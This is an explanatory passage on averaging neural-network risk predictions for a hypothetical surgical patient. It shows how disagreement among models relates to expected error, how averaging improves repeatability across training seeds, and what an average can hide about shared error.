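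The five models' predictions for the invented surgical patient average 0.12, with a variance of 0.0039. The table shows the squared errors for two possible values of the actual risk.

| Actual risk | One model picked at random | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.0039 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.0363 | 0.0324 |

If the hospital uses one model, that model's expected error includes the disagreement, so the disagreement is a lower bound on the expected error. If the hospital uses the average of the models' predictions, the disagreement is the amount of error that averaging removed. It doesn't measure the remaining error, because the average could be exactly right or far off with the same disagreement.

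Averaging also makes the prediction more repeatable. If the five risks came from different seeds, one network's prediction would have a standard deviation of about 0.062 across training runs, while an average of ten networks would have one of about 0.020. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues' steadier lists are an example. If a hospital used such an average and reported the spread of the individual networks' predictions, it would overstate how much the average depends on the seeds and still leave out any error the networks share.

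Dusenberry and colleagues object that an average alone hides disagreement the doctor ought to know about. For example, with a starting scale of 1, averaging 200 models would give the patient on the new treatment a risk close to 0.16 every time someone repeated the training, although none of the models had learned anything about the treatment.
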